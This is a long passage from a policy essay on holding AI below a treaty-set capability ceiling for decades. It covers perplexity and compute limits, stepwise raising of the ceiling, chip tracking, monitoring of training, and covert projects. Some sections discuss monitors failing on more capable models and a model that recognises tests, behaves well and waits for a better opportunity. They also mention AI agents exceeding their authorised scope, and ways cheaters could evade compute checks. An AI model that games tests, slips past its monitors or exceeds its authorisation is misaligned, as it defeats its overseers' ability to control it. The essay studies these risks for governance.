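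Aguirre would enforce the scheme mainly through liability at first, because he thinks governments can set that up faster than regulation. The makers of a system high on all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, and executives might face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Aguirre admits that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale disasters, and wants licences and safety standards to follow. Liability would work even less well for an exclusive international project, because governments would run it and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

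The three properties are a much better guide to danger than a FLOP count, but they are harder to measure and easy to change after an inspection. An engineer can turn a passive model into an agent by running it in a loop and connecting it to other software. Someone could also link several narrow systems that together cover most tasks. A drafter who uses this scheme should therefore apply it to what a system could become with modest effort, as Sanders and Casar do.

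### Perplexity

OpenAI proposes another unit. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it has not seen before. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next one. For a test text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token | earlier tokens)

The score falls as the model improves, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum score. Raising e to the power of minus the score gives the probability that the model typically assigns to the token that really comes next, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. These are the scores that Pachocki published, with that conversion added:

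| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities he links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki argues for the measure because it has stayed the same since the early models while tests of particular abilities kept changing, and because better prediction has repeatedly produced abilities nobody was aiming for. It also reflects improvements in methods, which a FLOP count does not.

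He acknowledges that perplexity has weaknesses as a measure. Companies train and test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger leaps in intelligence. The score also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

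The last weakness is serious for a treaty. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all of it.

The comparison problem looks easier to fix. Microsoft scored its MAI-2 Base model at 0.819, close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's test text and the same way of splitting text into tokens. But that text is OpenAI's internal code, so a developer who wanted a poor score could train a model that was weak at OpenAI's style of code and strong elsewhere. Members would need inspectors to choose varied texts and keep them secret.

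| Unit | How people measure it | How a developer could evade it | What makes it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count chips and running time | Use more computation after training | Better methods |
| Tested abilities | Set the system tasks | Train it to fail, or test it half-heartedly | Saturated tests and models that recognise them |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Expert judgement and tests | Add autonomy later, or link narrow systems | New ways of turning tools into agents |
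| Perplexity | Score predictions on unseen text | Improve the model after pretraining | Scores near the unknown minimum |

A treaty can combine limits on abilities, compute and perplexity. It would define the ceiling as a list of dangerous abilities, and presume that any system trained above a FLOP limit, or scoring below a perplexity limit, has them. The project could ask for an exception, but would have to show that the system lacks those abilities. Inspectors could then stop most forbidden work by counting FLOPs before a system is built, and would need the harder tests of ability only for the remaining cases.

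### Staying below AI that can automate AI research

Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone creates AI that can do AI research by itself. In 2025 they cited independent forecasts that put this somewhere between 2028 and 2033. Such a system would endanger the ceiling even if it never harmed anyone directly. A treaty banning research into better methods is practical partly because few people, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to do that research. If an AI had those skills, anyone with enough chips could run many copies of it, and each permitted data centre could become a research laboratory. The better methods the copies found would then make up for the limits on hardware.

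The ceiling has to leave a margin because this ability may arrive suddenly. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after a single upgrade, to the model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. If members set the ceiling only one upgrade below automated research, one misjudged upgrade would take them there.

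Plan A would set the ceiling much higher, at the level of the most gifted humans, and such systems could do AI research almost by definition. The plan therefore relies on guarded data centres and on rules that slow research into algorithms. Alignment researchers would have capable assistants that the MIRI draft would not allow, but the members would have to guard those assistants for as long as alignment remained unsolved, so Gan's warning about monthly risks applies strongly.

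Aguirre's cap is 1,000 times higher than MIRI's, but he intends it only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to stop AGI that could do great damage. At the historical rate, algorithmic progress would make up a factor of 1,000 in a little over six years. Members who expect to hold for decades should prefer MIRI's lower cap, because they need room for mistakes and for improvements that the treaty fails to prevent.

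### A ceiling below systems that already exist

AI may have already passed the right level for a ceiling. Pachocki says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, which on a strict reading would probably count as speeding up AI research. In 2026, AI agents also repeatedly acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, which suggests that people cannot reliably control some existing systems.

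The MIRI draft sets its limit low enough to ban training some existing models again, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and a limit that is too high would be much worse than one that is too low. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect. If a treaty took three years to take effect and methods improved at the historical rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Negotiators should therefore settle the limit last.

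Letting people keep existing models makes the ceiling easier to accept, but it leaves those models stronger than the new ones. The members have to stop people from improving the older models, because extra training or better tools could add abilities they lacked when the treaty began. During the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced model except to remove dangerous abilities or disable it. For a long halt, that clause is better than simply letting people keep using existing models.

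Withdrawing a dangerous model is much harder than never building it. Aguirre warns that a finished system creates enormous pressure to use it, and that others may steal or leak it. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are already public, so no government could recall every copy. Members can delete a model that only a few companies hold, but for public models they can only limit the number of chips people use to run them and assume in every later decision that copies still exist.

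### What people could still use

Companies would continue to find uses for the chatbots and coding tools that existed when the treaty began. Drug designers, weather forecasters and carmakers could also keep improving their specialised systems, as the MIRI draft allows.

A drafter can't exempt every narrow system. A system that only designs proteins might help someone make a biological weapon, and one that only does machine-learning research would threaten the whole ceiling. The exemption needs a list of permitted fields that excludes AI research and weapons. It also needs a check that the system is narrow, because developers often build specialised products from general models. Inspectors could test the product on tasks outside its field and refuse the exemption if it did well.

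Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes a different kind of system that might be capable and fairly safe. His "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with honest probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own. He suggests that researchers could use it to speed up science, including AI safety work, and that developers could use it to judge whether a more autonomous AI's next action would probably cause harm. If it worked, it might bring many of the medical benefits that make people want to open.

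A project might allow a passive system trained to predict somewhat more ability than an agent, but it would still have to set a ceiling, guard the model and filter the questions. Someone who stole the model could make it act as an agent by repeatedly asking it to predict what a skilled agent would do next and carrying out the answers. The model could also be used to work out how to build a superintelligence. Nobody has yet shown that a very capable system trained this way would stay passive, so the project would also have to test that before raising the ceiling.

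### Rules for raising the ceiling

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

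Altman and Brockman do not think alignment alone would justify lifting the limits. They write that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." People might not know what to ask of such a system or be able to tell whether its advice was good, and might end up approving whatever it proposed. If Altman and Brockman are right, the exit condition in most of the plans is incomplete. After solving alignment, members might still want a ceiling, set by how much people could understand.

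If the gap between AI and its overseers is what matters, as the claim implies, members who never solve alignment could still justify a higher ceiling by improving the overseers, with better monitoring tools or enhanced human intelligence. But understanding a system better is useful only if people can still stop it when they dislike what they see, which is the problem alignment was supposed to solve.

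OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitoring, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a perplexity limit until they reach a milestone, such as finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Neither he nor the company gives a number for the first limit, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce it. A treaty could use the same structure, but its drafters would have to set the number and decide who enforces it.

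Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a similar idea on the same day. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. He names no thresholds either. He thinks stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes people can build it safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." After decades of failed alignment research, the members' situation would fit that condition quite well.

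Some proposals limit how fast AI capability grows but not how far. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by about a year, which they say is probably not enough. Limits on speed give researchers more time at each stage, but if researchers never solve alignment, AI still reaches the same level of capability, only later.

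### Small steps add up

A stepwise rule has an obvious appeal for members who can't agree to open. Each rise looks modest beside a decision to build superintelligence, and each can rest on evidence from the last. The risks accumulate all the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that every step carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten steps is:

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

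| Risk per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

*Chance of at least one catastrophe, in the invented example.*

If each step carries a 2% risk, the total risk passes 30% on the 18th step. The earlier example gave a single deliberate opening the same 30% risk. Members might refuse that risk if someone proposed it openly, yet accept it over 18 separate steps. To keep the total risk of ten steps under 5%, they would have to hold each one to about 0.5%.

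Smaller steps are safer only if people learn something between them. Suppose the project would lose control at some unknown level, and there is an 18% chance that this level lies within the range the ten steps cover. If the project crossed the same range in 100 steps, the risk would still be 18%. If researchers had an even chance of seeing a warning just before the fatal step, and stopped when they saw it, the risk would fall to 9%. Much of the disagreement about stepwise raising is about whether such warnings would come in time. The MIRI researchers expect the hardest problems to appear too late, while many supporters of gradual development expect problems to show up early and in mild forms.

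The members also have to decide what counts as one step, because equal drops in perplexity would not bring equal gains in ability. Perplexity fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 is the same size, but Pachocki expects each further drop to add more ability as models approach the minimum perplexity. A fair rule would make the steps in perplexity smaller as the ceiling rose.

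### What could justify a single step

Without a general solution to alignment, the project can still try to show that one particular system, in one place, can't do serious harm even if it is misaligned. If the project asks to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the ceiling is 10^24, its case should begin with a list, written by its researchers before training, of what the new model will be able to do. Outsiders would check the list after training. If the model turned out to have a dangerous ability that wasn't on the list, the project would delete the model and the ceiling would go back down. This test would be hard to pass today. Pachocki says he doesn't know what abilities will appear at the next scores, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarks that nobody predicted which ones came with the earlier scores.

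The project should then test its safeguards against a model that is trying to beat them. Researchers could train one copy to misbehave in secret, for example by hiding faults in the code it writes, and see whether the monitors catch it without being told what to look for. A different team should try to break the containment with the model's help. The project has to run both tests on a model at the new capability level before giving it any real work, because monitors that could interpret the old model may not be able to interpret its successor.

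Successful trials give less assurance than they seem to. If the monitors catch the misbehaviour in all of 149 independent trials, the members can be 95% confident that the monitors miss it less than 2% of the time. Lowering that to 0.5% would take 598 trials. But these figures apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers thought of. A model that understood it was being tested could behave well every time and wait for a better opportunity. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could get justified confidence in either the alignment or the containment of such systems, and a good trial record would only partly resolve that doubt.

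The request should also state what the higher ceiling is for. If people want a new antibiotic and a narrow system can design it, the ceiling for general AI can stay where it is. If the purpose does require a more capable general model, the project could train one, use it only for that purpose inside one guarded building, and delete it. Members would then take the risk once, whereas a general rise would let the project build any number of such models and run them for years.

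Finally, the treaty should limit the total risk as well as the risk of each step. OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to monitor suggests that later steps will be more dangerous than earlier ones. Suppose the first step carries a 1% risk and each later step is half again as risky as the one before it. The total risk reaches 8% after four steps, 13% after five and 73% after ten. Members who had agreed at the start to accept no more than 10% would stop after four steps. They would then have to keep the ceiling at that level indefinitely, unless somebody solved alignment or found a much better way to contain AI.

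## Keeping AI under the ceiling for decades

Members who never vote to raise the ceiling still have to stop it from rising by itself, because a FLOP limit that nobody changes permits more capable AI every year. A developer's effective computing power is roughly:

effective compute = chips × speed of each chip × running time × g^t

Here g is the factor by which better methods multiply the value of each operation every year, and t is the number of years since the agreement began. A FLOP limit restricts the chips, their speed and their running time, but not g.

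### How fast a fixed limit erodes

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval under the MIRI draft, will match one of today's 10^24 runs after about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). Anyone could then train a system as capable as the original ceiling allowed without telling an inspector, and an approved run could produce a far more capable one.

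Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to repeat what another developer has already achieved. In December 2025 MIRI estimated that it is much faster, at 16- to 60-fold each year. At those rates, the same change would take 1.1 to 1.7 years.

The limit on unmonitored hardware also weakens as methods improve. The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At full speed, these perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, half of the 10^24 limit. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after about eight months those chips could do in a year what took 10^24 FLOP when the limit was set.

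| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 did | Years until one H100 could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 48 | 36 |
| 1.2-fold | 25 | 19 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |

These figures assume that chips run at full theoretical speed, which real training never reaches, and that methods developed in large data centres also work on a handful of chips. The most doubtful assumption is that the trend stays constant, because a 16-fold yearly improvement would compound to an implausible trillion-fold in ten years.

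A halt would probably slow catch-up progress most, because it depends on copying the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy. They train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that others have already proven, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for the United States to slow down even without a deal, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

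If all the leaders stopped, a cheater could still copy the models that already existed. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates might therefore apply until the cheater matched those models, but after that it would have to do original research. That research would be slower than today's, because researchers find better methods largely by running experiments on many chips, and the cheater would have fewer. AI assistants might offset some of the slowdown. Nobody has measured progress under a halt, so the 1.1-fold and 1.2-fold rows are guesses.

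Developers also get around a training limit by using more computation when a model runs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this is already the main way leading developers produce new capabilities, for example by repeated sampling (asking many times and choosing among the answers) or by combining several models' answers.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects that if developers spend extra computation mainly when customers use a model, open-weight models, which anyone can download, will become somewhat less important. People who download one would still need many chips to get its best performance. If developers instead spend the computation inside the laboratory to train the next model, anyone who obtains that model gets the benefit cheaply.

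### Lowering the threshold

To offset threefold yearly progress by lowering the FLOP limit, members would have to cut it from 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP over ten years. A single H100 could do that much arithmetic in under five hours. The allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to one after two and a half years.

Lowering the threshold burdens people with no interest in superintelligence, first universities and small companies and eventually anyone who owns a good computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try. If methods improved 1.2-fold a year, however, the threshold would take 25 years to fall to 10^22. Lowering it is therefore useful only if something else slows the improvement in methods.

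### Restricting research

The MIRI draft's research ban would reduce g directly, and it also covers work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea but think this one is necessary. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says only that limits on algorithmic progress may become necessary, depending on how capable AI already is.

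The ban would have to be very effective. If members treat the factor of 100 between the two MIRI thresholds as their safety margin, they would have to keep efficiency growth below about 26% a year for the margin to last 20 years, and below about 10% for it to last 50. The present trend is 200% a year. If the ban prevented nine out of ten doublings in efficiency, the margin would last about 42 years.

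Inspectors would enforce the research ban partly by checking that training runs between the two thresholds used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. The ban would limit scientific freedom and hinder alignment research, since forbidden techniques that make training cheaper would also make alignment experiments cheaper.

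The weakest point is research, which leaves fewer traces than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on training runs work only on monitored chips, so they cannot stop people from developing better methods in a secret data centre and using them there. Permitted AI models may also be good enough to do restricted research, so inspectors would have to check what people use them for. Since running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

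### Publishing research

Under Plan A, AI companies would publish their research. A company could not then hide a dangerous breakthrough, and a government would find it harder to secretly train a model to be loyal to that government. Rivals would have less reason to race against a leader that had no secrets. Inspectors would also know which methods to look for.

The companies would lose their trade secrets, but the bigger problem for a long hold is that a covert project could read the same papers. It would get every published improvement in g without doing the research, and its staff could work on whatever the papers left out. Under a research ban, it would have to make each advance itself.

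Members should choose between these approaches partly by how long they expect the deal to last. Plan A's writers expect it to end, so publishing progress may be worth doing to reduce rivalry in the meantime. But Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the world is more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If nobody ever learns how, each published improvement makes cheating permanently easier.

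Members who expect to keep the ceiling in place indefinitely could publish safety research and test results, and have researchers report confidentially to the inspectors anything that lowers the cost of training. The inspectors need that information anyway to set the threshold. Some results would be of both kinds, so an official would often have to decide which rule applied.

### Controlling or dismantling the chip supply

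A treaty can also limit the number of new chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers who propose a pause enforced through chips, points out that chipmaking depends on very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to deliver, and ASML gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that governments could monitor all the relevant facilities and prevent new ones with minimal effect on consumer hardware.

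Limiting chip supply would make permitted AI services scarcer, cost the chip industry a great deal of money, and leave existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so adding millions of registered ones does not make the hidden ones safer.

Over decades, the supply chain could also spread to more countries. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. *The Closing Window* says new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, but it mentions a speculative way of making chips without today's huge factories. Nobody can rule out such a method becoming practical in the next 50 years.

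Members would also have to decide whether to let registered chips accumulate. Forethought worries that a large stock would make any collapse more dangerous. Gan gives a partial counterargument. In his scenario, a company that pauses for the first 12 months adds about 0.03 to his measure of cumulative danger during the pause, but avoids about 0.20 later because it catches up quickly using the computing power that has grown in the meantime. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the danger. Gan also assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. His result covers a short pause by one company, so it gives little support for building up chips over decades.

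A more drastic option is to scrap the existing chips and dismantle the factories. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a forbidden project, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They didn't propose this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Scrapping the chips would end many AI services, and dismantling the factories would cause damage well beyond AI because some of them also make processors for phones and computers.

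This approach is weakest politically, since governments would have to destroy some of their most valuable industries before anyone had cheated. If governments did this, the protection might grow stronger over time, because chipmaking depends on skills that engineers learn on the job, and after 30 years few people would still have them.

### Chips that run AI but cannot train it

In October 2026 the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a middle course called a hardwired pause. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, the group asked whether a pause of at least ten years is feasible, assuming that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident either that others were pausing too or that they would detect cheating in reasonable time. The group concluded that such a pause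 is feasible.

Under the plan, manufacturers stop making chips that can train advanced models and switch to "inference-only" chips, which can run a finished model. As the new chips arrive, governments phase out most or all of the old ones. Until then, inspectors have to verify that the old chips are not training anything.

A chip runs a model by passing an input through a fixed set of numbers, the weights. To train a model, it must also calculate how each weight contributed to the error and adjust the weights to reduce it. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts the operations needed for training and specialises in those needed to run models, and that designers could make it run only approved models. The strictest version has one model's weights built into its circuit. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because models become outdated quickly, a drawback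 that a pause would remove.

Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, stresses that thieves or smugglers could not use these chips to advance AI. Krueger, a co-author of the proposal, also thinks it would not tank the American economy, because companies could keep selling AI services.

Restricting inference-only chips to approved models matters because inference is also part of training. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them attempt many problems, which is ordinary inference, and then adjusting the weights to favour successful attempts. If inference-only chips could run any model, a cheater could use millions of them for the attempts and a few hidden training chips for the adjustments. Chips that run only approved models prevent this, because a model is no longer approved once its weights change.

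Researchers could no longer train large models for science, so the group suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" for chips that can train such models. An exclusive project would probably be the main preserve, since its alignment researchers need to train models. It would then hold nearly all the world's legal training hardware, which would make the monopoly easier to enforce and theft from the project more dangerous.

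The proposal's weakest point is the transition. Manufacturers need time to produce the new chips, and anyone who hides old chips during that period keeps them. The new chips would also still run capable models, which could help people find better algorithms. The Mint article estimates that the plan could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. A 50-year hold would also be harder because people would want newer models, and the project would have to train each one and the members would have to agree that it was below the ceiling.

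| Remedy | What it restricts | Main cost | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the FLOP threshold | Size of legal runs | Inspectors reach ever smaller computers | Impossible to continue at threefold progress |
| Restrict research | Growth of g | Scientific freedom | Secret work leaves few traces |
| Publish research | Secret leads and the motive to race | Trade secrets | Helps covert projects |
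| Limit chip supply | New chips | Scarcer AI services | Existing chips, and new manufacturers |
| Dismantle chip factories | All chips, eventually | Industries well beyond AI | Governments must agree to it first |
| Inference-only chips | Training hardware | Science that needs training | Old chips hidden in the transition |

A research ban combines well with inference-only chips, because the ban protects against better methods and the chips against more hardware. Publication works against the ban and makes the most sense in a shorter deal. But a cheater can get around any combination by hiding enough old chips, so the members also need to know where those chips are.

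### Locating the chips

Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence services and police trace chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power use, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. They think voluntary registration would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Remote checks would not be enough either, since an owner could hide a chip and refuse to update its software.

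Plan A expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips, while Krueger reports that his group's analysis puts the achievable share above 99.9%. Fithian supports the higher figure by arguing that AI chips are expensive capital goods with a long paper trail. A business that spends $10 million on computers will declare the purchase to avoid losing large tax savings.

This argument works well for companies but less well for governments. A state that buys chips for a secret programme doesn't need a tax deduction, and it can falsify the records. State-backed projects are also the ones members should fear most, because they can pay for large facilities and keep inspectors out.

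A register also has to stay accurate as owners resell, move and scrap chips. If inspectors lost track of one chip in 1,000 each year, about 3% of the stock would be missing after 30 years, twice the share that Plan A expects inspectors to miss at the start. Many of the missing chips would be broken or worn out, but inspectors could not tell which. Members should therefore require inspectors to watch every old chip being destroyed, as arms-control inspectors have done with missiles.

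### Monitoring what the chips do

Inspectors who know where the chips are must also find out whether they are training models or running existing ones (inference). One way may be to measure their electricity use. In large training runs, thousands of chips usually calculate in step and then exchange their results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips could detect such training hidden among declared inference. The only evasion that weakened the detector was varying the amount of real work in each cycle.

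The meter's great advantage is that inspectors don't need to see anyone's data or models. But it detects synchronous training, in which the chips coordinate their timing, and a cheater with years to prepare could look for methods that need less coordination. *The Closing Window* lists distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites, among the ways governments could lose control.

A stronger approach is to verify the declared work itself. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an Alignment Forum post, at least one of three measures would be necessary for confidence that such checks substantially slow training:

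- Operators prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory.
- Operators wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so a training run cannot keep its progress.
- Inspectors recompute the outputs well enough to limit hidden messages to under 0.01% of the traffic, too little for the chips to train together.

The post's writer knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. Even if one met the 95% threshold, cheaters who could divert 5% of every registered chip's work would have more computing power than they would get from the 1.5% of chips that Plan A's inspectors never find. But they would struggle to coordinate work scattered across so many chips, which is why limits on communication between chips are so important.

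Scher and colleagues propose beginning with inspectors who have continuous physical access and developing tamper-resistant monitoring hardware later. This order suits a ceiling that must last for decades, because the members cannot wait for perfect monitoring tools and will have time to replace the first ones. However, the tools will be at their worst in the early years, when most of the old training chips still exist.

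### Tracking researchers

So few people have the skills to advance frontier AI that governments could interview them and notice if many disappeared into secret work. But a list of these people made in the first year would become outdated. A 35-year-old researcher on it would be 65 after 30 years, and the next generation would have learned from textbooks, old papers and permitted AI tools.

The members cannot stop teaching AI development, because alignment researchers need these skills, and so do the inspectors who judge whether an unfamiliar training method is legal. Governments would have to keep training people who could break the treaty, and track them throughout their careers. They would probably also need to offer these specialists good jobs, since a covert project could recruit them more easily if they were unemployed.

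Whistleblowing is nevertheless one of the best ways to discover a secret programme. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has a 0.1% chance of exposing the project in any year. A project with 500 people then has a 39% chance of exposure in one year and a 92% chance over five years. With 50 people, the five-year chance is only 22%. If AI assistants or better methods let a covert project use fewer people, whistleblowing becomes much less reliable.

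### A covert project over 40 years

Plan A imagines one covert project in detail, a Chinese programme hidden under a hydroelectric dam, and explains why it would probably fail. More broadly, as mentioned earlier, it estimates that a secret programme with 1.5% of the world's chips might gain a decisive lead in somewhat over a decade. The following invented example is simpler, counting only the final training run, and shows how the danger changes if the ceiling is kept in place for longer.

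Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips when the agreement begins, and a forbidden system needs 300,000 of them for two years. The Mint article similarly expects a run significantly beyond current systems to need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If inspectors miss 1.5% of the chips, the covert project has 300,000 and needs two years. If they miss 0.1%, it has 20,000 and needs 30 years. Because this difference is so large, members should use trial inspections to test the disagreement between Plan A and Krueger before relying on either figure.

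Suppose 10% of the hidden chips fail each year and the project cannot replace them. The stock shrinks, but better methods make each surviving chip more useful.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Starts immediately | Starts after 10 years | Starts after 20 years | Starts after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05-fold | 2 years | 3.5 years | 6.2 years | 19 years |
| 1.1-fold | 2 years | 2.2 years | 2.4 years | 3 years |
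| 1.2-fold | 2 years | 11 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |

*Time needed for one forbidden training run with 300,000 chips hidden at the start, in the invented example. The figures ignore chip failures during the run.*

Waiting helps the cheater if methods improve faster than about 11% a year, and helps the members if they improve more slowly. If methods improve threefold a year, a project that started after only five years would need about five days.

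An indefinite regime has to become more stable as it ages. This could happen as existing chips wear out, but only with an effective research ban and a halt to production of training chips. A cheater could also store chips unused, and these might last much longer than chips in a working data centre. If no chips failed, any improvement in methods would help the cheater.

The example leaves out the many smaller experiments that researchers have to run before the final run, and the fact that some large runs fail. In Plan A the covert project also has to overtake legal companies with billions of AI workers, which helps explain the longer estimate. Under a MIRI-style halt, legal AI would stay near its present level, so a smaller advance might give a covert project a decisive lead.

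Theft could make a covert AI project much faster. A Plan A world would eventually contain legal models as capable as the most gifted humans, and stealing one would let the project skip most of the training. The project could then run thousands of copies on its hidden chips to develop better algorithms. If the world halted at a lower ceiling, the models available to steal would be less capable.

Instruments alone won't expose a covert project, because somebody has to decide what the evidence means. An unexplained power reading could come from a meter fault or from illegal training, and an official who reports it may start an international crisis. In many of the hypothetical failures that Plan A describes, the monitoring works but regulators defer to companies or leaders explain the warnings away. After 30 years of false alarms, inspectors would find warnings even easier to explain away. The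 members could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which readings trigger an inspection.

### How long members have to react

In arms control, breakout time is the time between deciding to cheat and succeeding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from enough material for one bomb. *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a LessWrong post, applies the idea to AI. It notes that existing models already help researchers build their successors, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities would take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A higher ceiling therefore gives members less warning of a breakout.

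Over decades, members will also have less time to stop a covert project if they raise the ceiling in small steps or let better methods accumulate. Suppose such a project initially takes two years, and members need six months to notice it and another six to agree on a response and carry it out, which leaves a year to spare. If better methods cut the project to 11 months, members act a month too late, even though their inspectors are as good as before.

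Members can lengthen the breakout time by destroying old training chips, keeping research slow and keeping the ceiling low. They can also hold the remaining training hardware in a few guarded sites, so that a government that seized one would gain less. Detecting a project sooner has the same effect as lengthening the breakout time, and may be easier. Noticing it after two months instead of six would give members as much extra time to respond as adding four months to the breakout time.

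*The Closing Window* rates an inability to track new hardware as difficult to reverse, and the arrival of new AI paradigms or heavy use of inference as almost impossible. A method that let 1,000 hidden chips do the work of 300,000 would shorten every breakout time at once, and the members might not learn of it until a covert project had used it. They should estimate the breakout time every year and tighten the controls while it is still comfortably longer than the time they need to react.

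## Governing a project that may never end

Inspectors can report cheating to the members, but governments have to agree on a response. In an indefinite regime, most of those governments will have inherited rules they did not write.

People accept arrangements in an emergency that they would reject as permanent. States can accept two others holding all the votes for ten years if they expect to bargain again afterwards, and researchers can accept officials questioning them about their work if everyone expects the questioning to stop. If nobody ever solves alignment, the project's members have to judge these arrangements as permanent. They also have to plan for changes that a short agreement can ignore, such as the rise of a new leading power in AI.

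### Who votes

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues start with only the United States and China on the Executive Council so that the Council can change the rules quickly, though they expect other powerful states to negotiate for seats. The Council must explain any amendment to all the parties but doesn't need their consent.

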